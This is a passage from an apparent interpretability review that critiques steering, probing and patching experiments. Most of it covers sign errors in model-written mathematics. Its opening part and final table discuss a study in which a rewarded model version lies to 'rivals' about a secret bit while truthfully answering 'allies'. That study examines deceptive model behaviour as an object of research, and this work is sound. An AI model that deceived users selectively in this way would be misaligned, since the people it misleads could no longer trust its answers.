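None of these effects shows that the model uses the direction as a record of the truth. Steering towards a bit value of 1 made the instructed version answer "1" more often. If later layers read the bit from this direction and reversed it for rivals, the same steering should have produced more "0" answers. The result looks more like a push towards a particular answer, but the model may still read the bit somewhere else or reverse it before layer 32. The paper concludes, more cautiously, that steering can't separate the two explanations.

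The author steered only on rival trials. Applying the same push on ally trials would help show what the push changes. Answers to allies and rivals should move in opposite directions if it changes a bit that later layers still have to reverse for rivals, and in the same direction if it moves the model towards a particular answer.

In the same study, projecting out the direction left the model's behaviour unchanged. A newly trained probe could still read the bit perfectly from the remaining activation, so this result doesn't show that the model didn't need the information. Removing up to eight dimensions never brought the probe down to the level expected from shuffled labels. The author had planned the probe check in advance and so drew no causal conclusion from the null result.

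In the paper's patching experiment, copying the whole state from an ally trial into a rival trial flipped at least 95% of answers in matched versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The state at that site therefore affects the answer, but the patch changed the model's information about who was asking along with any information it held about the answer. A patch meant to isolate the bit should use source and base trials with the same role but different bits.

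### Sign errors in mathematics

Models sometimes write one wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation and carry out the remaining steps correctly. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied these errors in 4×4 determinants and integration by parts, using five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They replayed each model's own solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to find the layer where the sign it wrote had its largest lead over the other sign. For 70–100% of errors, depending on the model and task, that layer was in the last quarter of the network. They then chose a few late MLPs that contributed most to the lead.

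To steer, they subtracted α times each chosen MLP's component along a "minus" direction. Setting α = 1 removes the component, and setting α = 3 reverses it and doubles its size. The table gives the share of signs that changed at α = 3, first for determinants and then for integrals.

| Model | Wrong minus signs | Correct minus signs | Correct plus signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39%, 54% | 59%, 37% | 10%, 0% |
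| Mistral-Small-24B | 34%, 76% | 63%, 75% | 79%, 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35%, 81% | 95%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28%, 37% | 42%, 0% | 0%, no cases |
| Phi-4-14B | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% | 4%, 0% |

Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 minus signs in errors, so the effects in the first four models depend on the direction. But steering was not a way to correct mistakes. In Llama's determinants, it changed 42 minus signs in wrong solutions, 9 of which had been correct at that point. It also changed 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction represents something like "write a minus" rather than "this sign is wrong". Mistral is an exception because steering also changed its plus signs. Qwen's integrals are another because steering changed over a third of the wrong minus signs and none of the correct ones.

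The null result came from Phi and appeared in both tasks. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted it from earlier data before they scored the held-out cases. Since Phi also had the highest share of late decisions, they conclude that knowing where a model makes a decision doesn't tell us whether we can change it there.

Much of Phi's resistance to steering comes from the outcome measure, which counts only sign flips. In determinant errors, the sign Phi wrote had a median lead of 17.8 logits, so even a sizeable reduction could leave the answer unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues report that steering greatly reduced this lead without flipping the sign. When they chose the dose separately for each case, about half of the signs flipped. The direction therefore affects Phi's output, and the null result shows only that doses up to α = 3 at the chosen layers rarely overcome the lead.

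The evidence for the decision's location in Phi is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The logit lens shows where the sign's lead becomes visible, not which layers are needed to produce it. Replacing the outputs of Phi's 15 most important MLPs with their means reduced the lead by only 1.34 logits. In Llama, removing the sign component from five layers at once reduced the lead by 4.25 for determinants and 7.09 for integrals. But the same test found almost no effect in Mistral, where steering worked well, so removal doesn't reliably predict steering either.

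Agarwal and colleagues also patched activations at the token before the sign. Copying the average activation from correct solutions into wrong ones repaired almost nothing. Correct solutions also contain many minus signs, and the chosen layers did much the same thing in correct and incorrect solutions, which makes this result less surprising. The comparison varied correctness more than the next sign. Copying activations from errors into correct solutions broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral and none of 130 in Llama.

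To test Phi, a researcher could patch the state from a solution where the next sign is plus into one where it is minus, layer by layer, and measure how far one sign leads the other rather than count flips. Steering at all of the roughly 15 layers that help write the sign would then show whether the resistance comes from redundancy or from something else in the model.

### What each study leaves to test

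The second column gives the strongest conclusion that each null result supports.

| Study | What it ruled out | What it left open | Which test would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* | An average change of more than 2.5 points in accuracy from the main steering method at layer 16 | Whether reasoning depends on the overthinking direction, and why removing it did harm | Set the value along the direction to its typical level in correct or overthinking responses, with controls that change the activation equally |
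| Xun | A sizeable average effect of natural-sized shifts along the probe's weights late in training, if the response is roughly linear | Use along another direction or at another site, and control by larger doses | Patch the whole state in the final checkpoints, then only the value along the mean difference |
| Walsh and Barkett | Little beyond a consistent, large shift in wagers at one layer and token | Small effects, other sites, and whether Gemma bets differently after realised outcomes at all | Measure the difference in bets within matched pairs, then patch between them across layers and positions |
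| *The Truth Was Never Gone* | More than a very rare change in the rewarded version's lies from this direction at layer 32 | Whether the direction carries the secret bit or a push towards an answer | Apply the same push to ally and rival trials, and patch between trials that differ only in the bit |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Frequent sign changes in Phi at the chosen layers with α up to 3 | How much of Phi's resistance comes from its large lead and how much from redundancy | Patch between plus and minus cases, steer all the contributing layers together, and measure the lead |
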